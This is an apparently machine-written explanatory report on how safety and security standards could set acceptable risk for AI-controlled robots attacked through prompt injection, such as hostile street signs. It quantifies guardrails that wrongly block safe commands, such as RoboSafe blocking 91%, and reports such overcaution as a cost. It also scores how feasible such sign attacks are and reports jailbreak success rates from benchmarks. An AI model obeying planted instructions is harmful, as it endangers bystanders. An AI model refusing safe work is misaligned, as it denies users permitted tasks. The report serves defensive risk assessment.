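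ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate abuse, so it doesn't cover prompt-injection signs, even though they resemble triggering conditions in that the camera and software both work normally. If a shop puts up a "Turn left here" sign for people on foot and a car follows it into a pedestrian street, the standard covers the hazard, but not if someone puts up the same sign to misdirect the car. The car needs the same improvement in both cases, so a developer who prepares for innocent misleading signs will also stop some attacks. Tests with innocent signs will still underestimate the risk from attacks, because an attacker can keep rewording a sign until a car obeys it.

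UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is safe enough for a stated use. The standard lists hazards and common mistakes that the argument must address, and it requires the developer to monitor whether the argument's assumptions remain true after deployment.

A safety case suits AI models better than a failure rate does, because it can combine test results, physical limits and records from use. A developer could include a residual attack success rate and explain why the remaining attacks are unlikely to injure anyone. But UL 4600 sets no pass mark for safety, so two companies could submit well-organized safety cases for very different levels of risk.

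### AI inside a safety function

ISO/IEC TR 5469 divides AI technology into three classes. Class I is AI that developers can build and review under existing safety standards, such as a simple formula whose values an engineer chose by hand. For Class II, existing standards are only partly sufficient, but developers can fill the gaps with extra methods and tests. Class III is AI for which no known set of methods reduces the risk enough. Deep learning models are more likely to belong to Class II or III, though the conventional software that runs them may be Class I.

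The treatment also depends on how the model is used. At usage level A, the AI is part of the safety function, as when a neural network decides whether a person is in the robot's path. At level B, engineers use AI only while developing the safety function. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often the safety function has to act. At level D, the AI is separated from the safety function well enough to have no effect on it. A Class III model has a recognized route to acceptance only at level D.

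A robot maker will therefore want to classify its language model at level D and rely on a conventional scanner and emergency stop to protect people. This may be hard to justify. The language model can't switch off the scanner, but it chooses where the robot goes, which affects how often the scanner has to stop it, as happened with the forklift that drove at someone every week. Going by ISO/IEC's example, such a model seems to belong at level C, where Class III is not acceptable.

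For Class II, ISO/IEC use evidence from three stages in place of the missing failure rate: collecting the data, training the model and producing its outputs. At each stage, developers list the properties they want, choose methods to achieve them and set criteria for judging the results. For a network that detects people, the criteria might cover how many training images show someone crouching, and how uncertain the network may be before the robot stops. The developer then has to argue that meeting all these criteria satisfies one of the rules for tolerable risk. This last step is the weakest, because nobody has a formula for estimating deaths per year from how well the training images were chosen.

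Adding a human supervisor doesn't necessarily solve the problem. ISO/IEC give the example of an automated car that drives slowly because it has detected black ice. The driver doesn't see the ice, gets impatient and takes over.

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it describes options rather than setting requirements. Its successor, TS 22440, will set them. The German standards institute DIN's project entry, *Artificial intelligence*, describes Part 1 of TS 22440 as setting requirements for AI inside safety functions, for conventional functions that protect people from an AI system, and for AI tools that help engineers develop safety functions. ISO/IEC closed comments on a committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples, on 11 April 2026.

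The draft third edition of IEC 61508 relies on this work. It applies to Class I software directly and to Class II software in combination with TS 22440. For Class III, the draft says only that SILs can apply to the hardware that runs the software. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise a SIL 3 computer for running a robot's language model, but the rating would cover failures of the computer and would not make the model less likely to follow instructions on a hostile sign.

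For cars, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually called ISO/PAS 8800, covers the data, design, testing and evidence for a safety argument. Its first edition was published in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. In February 2026, ISO (2026) listed a proposal for a new part on definitions and concepts. The committee is still working on the vocabulary, which suggests that agreed numbers for acceptable risk from AI in cars will not come soon.

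### What the standards require for attacks

The draft third edition of IEC 61508 requires engineers to consider malevolent and unauthorized actions when they analyze hazards, and treats protective measures as essential if a security assessment finds a reasonably foreseeable threat. It leaves the measures themselves to separate security standards, and the scope statement for the version that went to the final vote keeps this division. The maker of a delivery robot would have to list hostile signs as a hazard, but IEC 61508 has no criterion for whether obeying 3% of them is acceptable.

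Risk assessment under IEC 61508 covers reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, so the maker can't exclude jailbreaks by calling them improper use. After Robey and colleagues' attack on a commercial robot dog, it would be hard to argue that jailbreaks are unforeseeable.

TR 5469 covers attacks on AI models in more detail. It separates inputs that break the software, such as one that overflows its memory, from inputs that make a working model give the wrong answer, such as hostile signs. It describes existing security standards as suitable for the first kind but insufficient for the second. It recommends working out how an attack would affect safety before deciding how much protection is appropriate, and suggests that a developer may sometimes omit protection if the only possible victims are also the only possible attackers. That might excuse a weak defense in a robot that its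 owner uses alone in a locked workshop, but not in one that shares a pavement with strangers.

The planned specification may not set a numerical limit on acceptable risk. A proposal published by BSI, the British standards body, describes its content as "general considerations" on how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system.

ISO/IEC also warn that protecting a system from attacks can conflict with keeping it safe. For example, an emergency stop has to work without a password because someone may need it to save a life, but this means an attacker can press it too.

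## Can a failure-rate target be applied to a deliberate attacker?

A failure-rate target can be applied only partly to a deliberate attacker. A developer can measure and limit how often an attack works once someone tries it. But a target such as one dangerous failure in 10 million hours also depends on how often people try, and engineers disagree about whether to estimate that at all. Those who prefer not to estimate it can rate the attack's difficulty, choose the type of attacker the machine must withstand, or assume the attack happens and assess only its consequences.

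### The argument against attack probabilities

Peter Bernard Ladkin (2017) argues in "The Notion of Security Risk", a chapter of *A Critical-System Assurance Manifesto*, that engineers can't assign a probability to a person's decision to attack. Safety standards define risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, and he considers that definition misplaced in security.

Suppose the delivery robot has a flaw that makes it drive into the road when it reads a certain phrase. While nobody knows about the flaw, the robot reads the phrase only by accident, and engineers can estimate how often this happens, as they would for any other fault. Once someone knows what the phrase does, the frequency depends on whether that person wants to use it and can get near a robot. Ladkin asks how an engineer would estimate the probability that this person has just argued with a lover and wants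 to do damage.

Ladkin's strongest point is that the danger can change while the machine stays the same. A labor dispute could raise attacks on a delivery company's robots from none to dozens a day. His example is a protective device in a building's electrical system that malfunctions about once a year. An intruder who can reprogram it could make it malfunction every day, while the safety analysis would still be based on a rate of once a year.

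Ladkin replaces probability with a rating of how few obstacles remain between a vulnerability and the harm, and combines this rating with the severity of the hazard. At level 1, nobody knows about the vulnerability. At level 2, someone knows about it but nobody has a way to exploit it, and at level 3, a working exploit exists. Levels 4 and 5 apply only to attacks that alter the machine itself, for example with malicious code. At level 4, the attacker has a way to get the code in, and at level 5, the code is already there. A hostile sign alters nothing inside the robot, so it can't go above level 3.

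This rating doesn't require guessing at motives, but it omits most of what a developer learns from testing. Once one working sign exists, a robot that obeys 3% of hostile signs and a robot that obeys 90% are both at level 3. Ladkin suggests also grading exploits by how hard they are to use, but he leaves that grade out of the final rating. A developer couldn't use the rating to decide whether a better guardrail was worth adding.

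### The argument for estimating them anyway

A company's decision to deploy a robot depends on how many attacks it will face, even if the company never estimates that number. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, argue for making such estimates explicit. They calculate yearly damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. Where data are missing, experts give a best guess and a range, and a simulation combines the ranges into a range for yearly damage. The team, from SaferAI, has applied the method to AI-assisted hacking, with damage measured in dollars, but not to robots.

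The best argument for numerical estimates is that people can check them. If a model predicts that losses will rise tenfold and they don't, someone can find the mistake. A prediction that losses will rise "significantly" is much harder to prove wrong. People can also compare a number with a regulator's limit.

Experience can sometimes put an upper limit on how often attacks happen, too. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years limits how high their rate could be. By the rule of three, a company whose 500 robots each worked 2,000 hours last year without an attack could be 95% confident that the rate was below three per million hours.

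By Ladkin's reasoning, that bound holds only if people behave next year as they did last year. It could fail once someone posts a video of a sign that works against the robot. The company may also have missed attempted attacks, because a robot that ignores a hostile sign leaves no incident to record.

Asplund, McDermid and colleagues (2018), in *Rapid Integration of CPS Security and Safety*, take a middle position. They agree that historical data are a poor guide because attackers invent new methods, but they still rate probabilities as high, medium or low. In one of their examples, security engineers wanted a password on a control that temporarily made a ship's engines more efficient at the cost of wear. Safety engineers objected that the crew might be locked out in an emergency. The probability of misuse was high with no protection, and the probability of a lockout was high with a password.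 A physical lock on the room made the probability of misuse medium and that of a lockout low, so the engineers could choose the lock without knowing the number of attacks per hour.

For a robot, much of the disagreement goes away if the developer separates the attack success rate from the number of attacks. Ladkin's objection doesn't apply to the success rate, which is measured in tests against a specified attacker. A developer can set a limit on that rate and publish a range for the number of attacks, with a list of events that would invalidate that range.

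### Rating how hard an attack is

The Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, scores attacks by the effort they take, which it calls attack potential. An evaluator adds up points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment required, so easier attacks get lower scores. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) lists the bands: up to 9 points is "basic", 10 to 13 "enhanced-basic", 14 to 19 "moderate", 20 to 24 "high", and anything more "beyond high".

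ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity engineering standard for road vehicles, offers a version of this as one of three example methods. Engineers first identify what an attacker could damage and rate the impact on road users. They then work out the possible attack paths, score each one, and convert the score into a feasibility rating. Up to 13 points means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. If several paths lead to the same harm, the easiest one normally counts. The last step before deciding what to do is to look up the risk value in a matrix, which Unger, Arzoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Assessment Graphs*, reproduce:

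| Impact | High feasibility | Medium | Low | Very low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Major | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Moderate | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The standard is for road vehicles, but the method also works for the delivery robot. Suppose the attacker wants to use a sign to send the robot into traffic. Someone could die, so the impact is severe. The next table scores the attack in three situations, using the standard's example points as given in *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026). The choice of points in each situation is illustrative.

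| Factor | Possible points | Expert finds a working sign | Less skilled person finds one with AI help | Anyone copies a published sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0, 1, 4, 17, 19 | Up to 6 months: 17 | Up to 1 month: 4 | Up to 1 day: 0 |
| Expertise | 0, 3, 6, 8 | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 | Layman: 0 |
| Knowledge of the robot | 0, 3, 7, 11 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 0, 1, 4, 10 | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
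| Equipment | 0, 4, 7, 9 | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | | 24 | 8 | 1 |
| Feasibility | | Low | High | High |
| Risk value | | 3 | 5 | 5 |

The result is a category used to rank attacks for treatment. A risk value of 5 puts this attack ahead of one rated 3, but it doesn't mean five injuries a year or five times the risk of a 1. The value would be 5 whether people put up fifty signs a day or none in ten years. An engineer therefore can't compare it with a safety integrity level, which limits the number of dangerous failures per hour.

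A residual attack success rate barely affects the score either, because it changes only the time an attacker needs to find a sign that works. Suppose each try takes five minutes and has an independent chance of success. At a 30% success rate, the attacker needs about 17 minutes on average, and at 3%, just under three hours. Both times are under a day, so both score 0. A guardrail that stops 99% of previously successful attacks would cut the rate from 30% to 0.3% and raise the average to about 28 hours. That adds one point, which would leave the risk value at 5.

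Other small judgments matter far more. If the analyst counts the expert's practice robot as specialized equipment, the first total rises from 24 to 28 and the risk value falls from 3 to 2. Breier and Hou found a similar problem with an attack that uses an electromagnetic pulse to make a chip skip a security check. The attack scored 27 points (very low feasibility) for the first person to develop it, 21 (low) for a stranger with brief access to the vehicle, 15 (medium) for a workshop employee who copies it, and 11 (high) for someone who copies it on their own vehicle, although the chip was equally weak in all four cases. Breier and Hou also cite criticism from the car industry that the scoring gives inconsistent results, partly because analysts disagree about what "window of opportunity" means.

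The standard's other two methods avoid some of these judgments but give engineers even less information. One is based only on how the attacker reaches the target, and rates every attack that needs physical access as very low. The other also includes factors such as complexity, but its formula gives every physical attack the same rating. An attack that uses a sign read by the robot's camera doesn't fit the categories well, since the attacker has to be on the street but never touches the robot.

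Breier and Hou propose rules that would make the scores harder to manipulate. Engineers should normally rate an attack as if the attacker were copying a known method, and should give a component no credit for resisting it until they have evidence beyond a description of its countermeasures. For the most serious cases, that evidence must be test results from hardware and software representative of the finished product. The rules are for attacks on car electronics, but they would suit guardrails well. A robot's guardrail could get credit from an adaptive test on the version for sale, but not from the supplier's statement that the robot has one.

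A forthcoming specification, ISO/SAE PAS 8475, introduces the closest thing this field has to a target, called *targeted attack feasibility*. It is the rating for how feasible an attack may be after the developer has added defenses, such as "low or below". A robot maker could adopt it as a risk acceptance criterion, but it would limit how easy an attack may be, not how often one may succeed.

### Choosing which attacker to withstand

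IEC 62443, a family of security standards for industrial automation, defines its security levels by the threat each one protects against. Level 1 protects against casual or accidental violations. Level 2 protects against deliberate attackers with simple means, few resources, general skills and low motivation. Level 3 protects against attackers with sophisticated means, moderate resources and motivation, and skills specific to industrial control systems. Level 4 protects against attackers with extensive resources and high motivation.

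Engineers applying this to a robot would divide it into zones, such as the AI planner and the safety controller, and identify the communication channels between them. They would choose a target level for each zone and channel, select components that can meet it, and check the level the finished system achieves. They might choose level 3 for the safety controller, because a successful attack there could disable the emergency stop, and level 2 for the system that books deliveries.

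This makes the guess about attackers explicit, so a customer can dispute it. But the standard's seven basic requirements are mostly about preventing unauthorized access, for example by checking who is logged in and restricting the flow of data. A hostile sign needs no unauthorized access, because the delivery robot's camera is supposed to take in whatever is on the street, so a robot could meet level 4 in every zone and still obey 3% of hostile signs.

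Malm, Berger and colleagues (2024) examined whether engineers could combine these security levels with safety integrity levels in *Comparison of cybersecurity and functional safety risk assessments*, a report from the Finnish research center VTT. They report no correlation between the two. Failure rates per hour describe random faults, while an attack depends on the attacker's resources, knowledge and motivation and on the system's weaknesses, factors they describe as "not random". A machine can have a high safety integrity level and a low security level, or the reverse.

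VTT's researchers therefore recommend estimating the two kinds of risk separately. They want safety and security engineers to identify risks together, since either group may miss some, and to choose protection together, since a measure that improves safety can harm security, and vice versa. A fault tree, which starts with an accident and works back to its possible causes, can include both broken parts and attacks. Engineers usually repeat a safety assessment when the machine changes or someone discovers a new risk, but they also have to repeat a security assessment when only the threat changes.

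Malm and colleagues held workshops with three makers of mobile machines and drew on seminar presentations by four other companies. All seven companies mentioned IEC 62443, and they kept their safety and security assessments separate. The researchers concluded that there was no leading method for assessing security risk, which made it hard for a company to prove that its security was adequate.

### Assuming that the attack happens

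Engineers can also set the probability of a successful attack to one. The VTT report quotes a definition of layered defense from the IEC 62443 family that already assumes any single protection "may, and probably will, be defeated".

For the delivery robot, the engineers would assume that an attacker controls everything the AI model does. They would list the worst things the robot could do given its weight, speed and location, and cross off any that a safeguard outside the model would prevent. The company would then decide whether it could tolerate the rest. In the ISO/SAE 21434 matrix, this means reading only the column for high feasibility, where a severe impact scores 5.

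One method is to assume that an attack will succeed and judge the machine by the worst harm it could then do. This doesn't require guessing at attackers' motives or skills, and the answer stays valid when attackers improve. It works well for a robot vacuum cleaner, which can't do much harm even under an attacker's full control. But a driverless car that can travel at motorway speed can always kill someone, so a company that used only this method would never deploy one. Even reducing the attack success rate from 90% to 3% wouldn't change the answer. The method makes most sense as a first check. If the worst outcome is minor, the success rate hardly matters, but if someone could die, the developer also needs evidence that the attack is difficult.

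### Adding attackers to the safety case

A safety case can combine all these kinds of evidence. In *Security-Informed Safety*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013) examined how an outline safety case for a device such as a medical infusion pump would change if someone might attack the device. The hazards remained the same, but the likelihood that a hazard would lead to an accident could change, because the original argument had assumed that nobody meant harm.

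The paper's revised case describes the attackers and their resources. It separates design-basis threats, which the design must withstand, from threats beyond it, which the designers either considered too unlikely or didn't think of. It also treats "safe now" and "safe in future" as separate claims. The second is harder to support because protection weakens as attackers and their technology improve, which may shorten the time a device can stay in service. According to the paper, it would probably be difficult to show that security risks were as low as reasonably practicable, the British legal test.

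*Impact of security on safety*, guidance by Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher published by the University of York, describes a later application to an experimental self-driving vehicle. Safety and security specialists reviewed the data passing between the vehicle's components. For each connection, they asked what would happen if the data were missing or wrong, and they included deliberate interference among the possible causes.

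The team assumed sophisticated attackers with expert knowledge of the vehicle, because anyone could buy one and practice on it once it was on sale. They did not estimate how many such people there were. The review found credible threats to the machine learning components if an attacker could alter their inputs or outputs, and it recommended checking that the camera feed was live and the picture was good enough. It also identified the emergency stop as a possible hazard, because an attacker might trigger it in the middle of a junction. The vehicle was a research prototype not developed to any automotive standard, so a production car might have fewer weaknesses, but the assumption about attackers would apply equally to it.

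### Ratings that expire

All the ratings based on difficulty share a weakness, because attacks get easier. The first person to find an attack may need months and rare skills, but the next needs only the instructions. The Common Criteria's rules for smart cards account for this by scoring the work of finding an attack separately from the work of using it later. ISO/SAE 21434 doesn't make this distinction. Breier and Hou point out that vehicles can stay in service for well over a decade, which leaves plenty of time for an attack to spread.

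AI can make an attack easier before anyone publishes it. In the delivery robot example, AI help cut the score from 24 to 8. Even if AI had saved only time and the attacker still had to be an expert, the score would have been 11, which is still high feasibility. The standard gives 17 points for an attack that takes up to six months and 4 for one that takes up to a month, so a tool that speeds up the work can move an attack's feasibility straight from low to high.

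The most direct evidence on robots comes from *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used an AI hacking tool to examine a robotic lawnmower, a powered exoskeleton and a window-cleaning robot. They report finding 38 vulnerabilities, three to five times faster than experts would have. They conclude that anyone with such a tool can now do work that used to take months of specialized research.

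The experiment supports a weaker conclusion. Human operators guided the tool, the times were approximate, and several of the researchers work for a company that sells robot security. A separate human team got similar results on the exoskeleton in about five hours, so breaking into that robot had never taken months. Under ISO/SAE 21434, five hours and one hour both score 0 for time. The rating would fall only if the tool let less skilled people do the work, and the study didn't test beginners. It found that all three robots lacked basic checks on who was connecting to them. Lowering the success rate of hostile signs on such a robot would do little to stop an attacker who could send it commands directly.

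Evidence from other fields also suggests that attacks now require less skill. Specialists in online fraud and abuse, interviewed for *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026), said that scams now take less expertise and time. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) describes a similar change in writing malicious software. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) suggests that attackers can now get the knowledge they need so easily that their knowledge may no longer be worth rating, and that the resources an attack takes may matter more.

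*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (February 2025) found, more reassuringly, that AI helped people learn known techniques faster but did not let complete novices carry out whole attacks. The models it assessed are now far out of date, and it warned that the next ones could be more worrying.

AI lowers the score mainly by saving the attacker time and expertise, which supplied 23 of the 24 points for the hostile sign. An attacker who wants to secretly replace a circuit board in someone else's robot still needs access (10 points) and specialized equipment (4 points), so that attack would score at least 14, or medium feasibility, even if AI made the rest effortless. A developer can therefore rely longer on a rating that comes from physical obstacles than on one that comes from the attacker's lack of skill.

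Developers can also replace some of the guesswork with tests. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), which models attacks on banks, proposes using evaluations of AI hacking ability to estimate what attackers can do. It calls this the most important and least settled input in its model. A robot maker could similarly run the newest available AI model against its robot and score the result. Tools such as DefenseWeaver, described in *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025), already score the five factors automatically, which should make frequent reassessment easier. A rating should carry the date and the name of the AI model used, and expire when a more capable model comes out.

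## How can an attack success rate be turned into a rate of injury?

The rate of injury is the attack success rate multiplied by three other numbers: how many attacks a robot faces in a year, how likely a hijacked robot is to create a hazard that nothing stops, and how likely that hazard is to hurt someone. Developers can measure the success rate, but the number of attacks is mostly a guess because hardly anyone publishes counts of attacks on robots in use.

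### The conversion

Call one attacker's whole effort against one robot a campaign, whether it involves a single sign or 200. Then:

hazards per hour = (*N* × *s* × *u*) / *T*

The table gives an example for the delivery robot. Every value in it is an assumption.

| Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| *N*, campaigns per robot per year | 1 |
| *s*, chance that a campaign succeeds | 5% |
| *u*, chance that the hijacked robot creates a hazard that nothing stops | 10% |
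| *T*, operating hours per year | 2,000 |

The result is 1 × 0.05 × 0.1 / 2,000, or 2.5 × 10^-6 hazards per hour. That is one hazard in 200 years for a single robot. If we also assume that one hazard in ten injures someone, the robot causes 2.5 × 10^-7 injuries per hour, and a company with 10,000 of these robots should expect about five injuries a year.

A campaign can include many attempts, so *s* has to be the chance that at least one works. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) measured something similar in an online game in which players tried to get a password out of a chatbot. Between 2.9% and 6.4% of the players who reached the level with all defenses combined beat it. The 5% in the example is therefore believable for a chatbot facing persistent amateurs, but a robot could be easier or harder to attack.

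The value of *u* depends on what the testers counted as a success. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five kinds of jailbreak on simulated household robots. The RoboGuard guardrail did not intervene in 82% of attacks, but only 24% of attacks ended in the harmful result. If a developer uses the 82% figure, *u* needs to allow for plans that fail. The 24% figure already excludes those failures, so *u* should then cover only safeguards missing from the simulator, such as an emergency stop.

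### Working back from a target

Rearranging the formula gives the highest success rate that meets a target:

*s* = (target × *T*) / (*N* × *u*)

| Target, hazards per hour | Campaigns per year | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-6 | 1 | 2% |
| 10^-7 | 1 | 0.2% |
| 10^-6 | 100 | 0.02% |

The first target, 10^-6, is the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2. The comparison is rough, because those levels limit failures of a protective function rather than hazards. By the rule of three, showing that fewer than 0.02% of campaigns succeed would take about 15,000 campaigns with no successes.

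Dividing injuries by operating hours can make a robot look safer just because it runs longer. If the robot works 4,000 hours a year instead of 2,000 and still faces one attack campaign, its hourly injury rate halves but the same number of people get hurt. A yearly figure is fairer if the number of attacks doesn't depend on how long the robot works.

The acceptable attack success rate also varies greatly between machines. Suppose each of the four machines below is allowed to cause at most one serious injury per 10 million operating hours. The inputs are again assumptions.

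| Machine | Campaigns per year | Unstopped hazard after a hijack | Serious injury per hazard | Hours per year | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum cleaner | 1 | 10% | 0.01% | 300 | Any |
| Warehouse arm beside trained staff | 0.1 | 5% | 20% | 4,000 | 40% |
| Humanoid in a home | 1 | 30% | 10% | 1,000 | 0.33% |
| Driverless taxi | 10 | 10% | 30% | 4,000 | 0.13% |

A guardrail that lets 5% of campaigns through would be good enough for the vacuum cleaner and the arm, but far too weak for the humanoid and the taxi. The arm's limit is 120 times as high as the humanoid's, mainly because few outsiders get near it and a scanner can safely stop it. If we assume people would attack a home humanoid only once in ten years, its limit rises to 3.3%.

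### Which input matters most

Strengthening one test attacker raised the attempt-level attack success rate against the same coding agent about 34-fold, from 2.68% to 90.93%. Purely as an illustration, if those percentages are applied to the robot, with the other inputs unchanged and one attempt per campaign, its hazard rate rises from 1.3 × 10^-6 per hour, just above the 10^-6 target, to 4.5 × 10^-5 per hour, 45 times the target.

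The increase is much smaller for a persistent attacker. When each attacker had 200 attempts at a scenario, the share of scenarios with at least one success rose about 1.5-fold, from 68% for the weaker attacker to 100% for the stronger one. The weaker attacker already succeeded so often that the share had little room to rise.

No probability can exceed 100%, so *s* can rise at most 20-fold from 5%, and *u* at most tenfold from 10%, but the number of campaigns, *N*, has no such limit. If fifty passers-by a day each try a sign on the delivery robot, *N* is about 18,000 instead of 1. *N* can therefore change the answer more than any other term in the formula, and developers know the least about it.

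### How often do people attack robots?

No public source seems to give a number of attacks per robot per year. The best data on planted instructions come from the web. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 12,075 instructions aimed at AI systems, on 9,676 pages. That is about one page in 124,000, so an AI agent that read 1,000 random pages a day would encounter about three a year. In separate trials, 13 models followed planted instructions at most 8% of the time when given a page as plain text, and 0.2% to 1.1% of the time when given it with its structure intact. At 1%, the agent would follow a planted instruction about once every three decades.

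That calculation would be a poor guide to robots, though. Website operators had planted about 81% of the instructions themselves, and the most common one told the AI to return random numbers. Khodayari and colleagues also searched for known phrases, which would miss a well-disguised attack. And anyone who wants to attack a delivery robot will put a sign on its route, so the signs it reads aren't a random sample of the world's signs.

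Most records about robots count weaknesses rather than attacks. *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026) reports on a database of publicly disclosed flaws that a group of robot hackers opened on 2 December. The group judged that 81 of 255 robot-specific flaws could have serious physical effects, but that count doesn't measure how often anyone has used them. The article also describes a flaw, now fixed, that let someone with one Shark vacuum cleaner send commands to other Shark vacuums. A researcher demonstrated it on two he had bought, and there is no public evidence that criminals have used it. The 58 attack records in Liu and colleagues' survey come from research papers rather than incidents.

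Some attacks have happened. *Two Ways to Break a Robot*, a paper by the investment firm Activant, describes strangers who took over Ecovacs vacuum cleaners, chased pets with them and shouted profanities through their speakers until the owners turned them off. Geer quotes an interviewee who knows of several reported cyberattacks on collaborative robots, but adds that the details often stay private. Neither account gives the number of robots in use, so we can't calculate a rate from them. The Ecovacs hijackers also took over the vacuums' controls directly, so their attacks wouldn't count toward *N* for hostile signs.

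The number of attackers may be growing. Anthropic found that more people were using AI for cyber operations, and that the share it rated medium or high risk rose from 33% to 56% in under a year. This is a reason to plan for a higher *N*, but the study covered computer hacking in general, so it can't be used to calculate *N*.

A company could try counting attacks on its own robots from the guardrail's log, but false alarms would far outnumber real attacks. In Wang and colleagues' test, one of the least intrusive guardrails wrongly blocked 2.68% of safe instructions. If a robot receives 10,000 safe instructions and one attack a year, that guardrail will log about 268 false alarms and, at best, one real attack. Someone would have to review them all, and the log would still omit every attack that the guardrail missed.

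### Published models that chain these factors

Researchers have built several models that multiply similar factors, but none of them produces an injury rate that a robot maker could use.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) estimates the yearly risk from novices who want an AI assistant's help in causing large-scale harm. It multiplies the number of attempts by the average chance of success and the damage from a success. To account for safeguards, a red team measures how long it takes to get around them, and the model compares this with how long attackers are willing to spend. If most attackers would give up after a month, a safeguard that adds two months of work removes most of the risk, even though a patient attacker can still get around it.

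This is a useful way to think about a robot until someone publishes a working sign, after which everyone else needs almost no time to attack. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer also has a month to respond to a new attack, because the harm they consider takes attackers weeks to carry out. They leave faster harms as an open question, and a robot can hurt someone seconds after obeying a sign. They call their calculation a "toy model" with highly uncertain inputs, but they also warn that combining many cautious assumptions can lead to false alarms and needless burdens on companies.

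*From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues, 2026) applies a risk formula to a warehouse robot whose sensor data an attacker has corrupted. The formula multiplies attack frequency by scores for reachability, exploitability, severity and how far the damage spreads, then divides by the effectiveness of the controls. Effectiveness is the chance of a catastrophe without the controls divided by the chance with them. For the robot it is about 1.5, because the controls cut the chance of a catastrophe within 0.75 seconds from about 77% to 51%.

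The final risk score is about 2.56 million, compared with 966,000 for an AI agent at a bank. The scores have no unit, and Karim and colleagues explain that they are only for comparison and don't correspond to money or physical losses. A robot maker could use the model to check whether faster containment helps more than another control, but couldn't compare its score with a legal limit on deaths or injuries.

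SaferAI's method, described earlier, gives its results in dollars a year. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack. For one of them, ransomware against smaller businesses, nine security experts estimated how much AI would help the attackers. They disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about probabilities. Language models asked to play the experts gave probabilities within 6% of the human estimates on average, but some of their quantities were up to 70% lower.

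This partly supports the idea that *N* is the weakest input. But across all nine models, each of the four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty in total risk, so better data on attack frequency alone would leave most of that uncertainty in place. Murray and colleagues don't recommend using their exact numbers for decisions yet. Data are scarce even for cybercrime, which is much more common than attacks on robots, because attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often hide successful attacks.

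For now, these chains are better for comparing two defenses than for deciding whether a robot is safe enough. If a new guardrail halves *s* and nothing else changes, injuries halve too, whether the robot faces one campaign a year or a thousand. The developer needs *N* only to judge whether the remaining injuries are acceptable, or whether the guardrail is worth its cost.

### What it costs to block safe commands

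A guardrail helps only when someone attacks, but its mistakes affect ordinary users every day. The table uses results from Wang and colleagues, with GPT-4o as the planner. The last column assumes 10,000 safe commands and one attack a year.

| Guardrail | Attacks that ended in a hazard | Safe commands blocked | Safe commands blocked per hazard prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.74% | None | n/a |
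| Llama Guard 3 Vision, checking the text of the request | 20.10% | 2.68% | 970 |
| AgentSpec | 35.55% | 3.36% | 2,800 |
| RoboSafe | 5.75% | 91.00% | 22,000 |

RoboSafe was the strongest defense but practically unusable. With it, robots completed 11% of safe tasks, compared with 65% without a guardrail, and took more than four times as long. Its developers had reported 89% completion and hardly any delay. The two teams used different tasks, so a buyer can't assume either result would hold in a new building.

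At 100 attacks a year instead of one, every figure in the last column falls by a factor of 100. Llama Guard would then block about ten safe commands for each hazard it prevented, which many owners might accept. At one attack a year, it would block 970, which may be too many for a vacuum cleaner but reasonable for a machine that could kill someone. The same guardrail can therefore be worth having on a busy street but too disruptive in a locked warehouse, where attacks are rarer.

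*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) builds such penalties into the robot's decisions. The penalty is 20 points for executing an unsafe command, 4 for refusing a clear one, and 1 for asking an unnecessary question. Asking about an unsafe command has a penalty of 2, because the person may insist. If a command is clear with probability *p* and otherwise unsafe, the expected penalty is 20(1 − *p*) for executing, *p* + 2(1 − *p*) for asking, and 4*p* for refusing. To minimize it, the robot should execute when *p* is above 18/19, or about 95%, refuse when *p* is below 40%, and ask in between.

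If the penalty for an unsafe execution is 100 points instead of 20, the robot needs to be 99% sure that an instruction is safe before executing it. Derner describes the penalties as preferences, so a manufacturer has to choose them, but it can show them to a regulator. CATWAY executed none of 142 unsafe test instructions. By the rule of three, the true execution rate for similar instructions could still be as high as about 2%. An attacker would also look for commands that the model is confidently wrong about, where a high *p* offers no protection.

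Pfister and colleagues combine security and usefulness in a single score:

*V* = (1 − *λ*)*Q* + *λR*

Here *Q* is the share of attackers who fail, *R* is the share of legitimate sessions that the defense doesn't block, and *λ* is the weight on usefulness. The formula can rank defenses once someone has chosen *λ*, but that choice depends on the hardest question, which is how often the robot will meet an attacker. A robot that meets one attacker for every million users needs a very different weight from one that meets an attacker every day.

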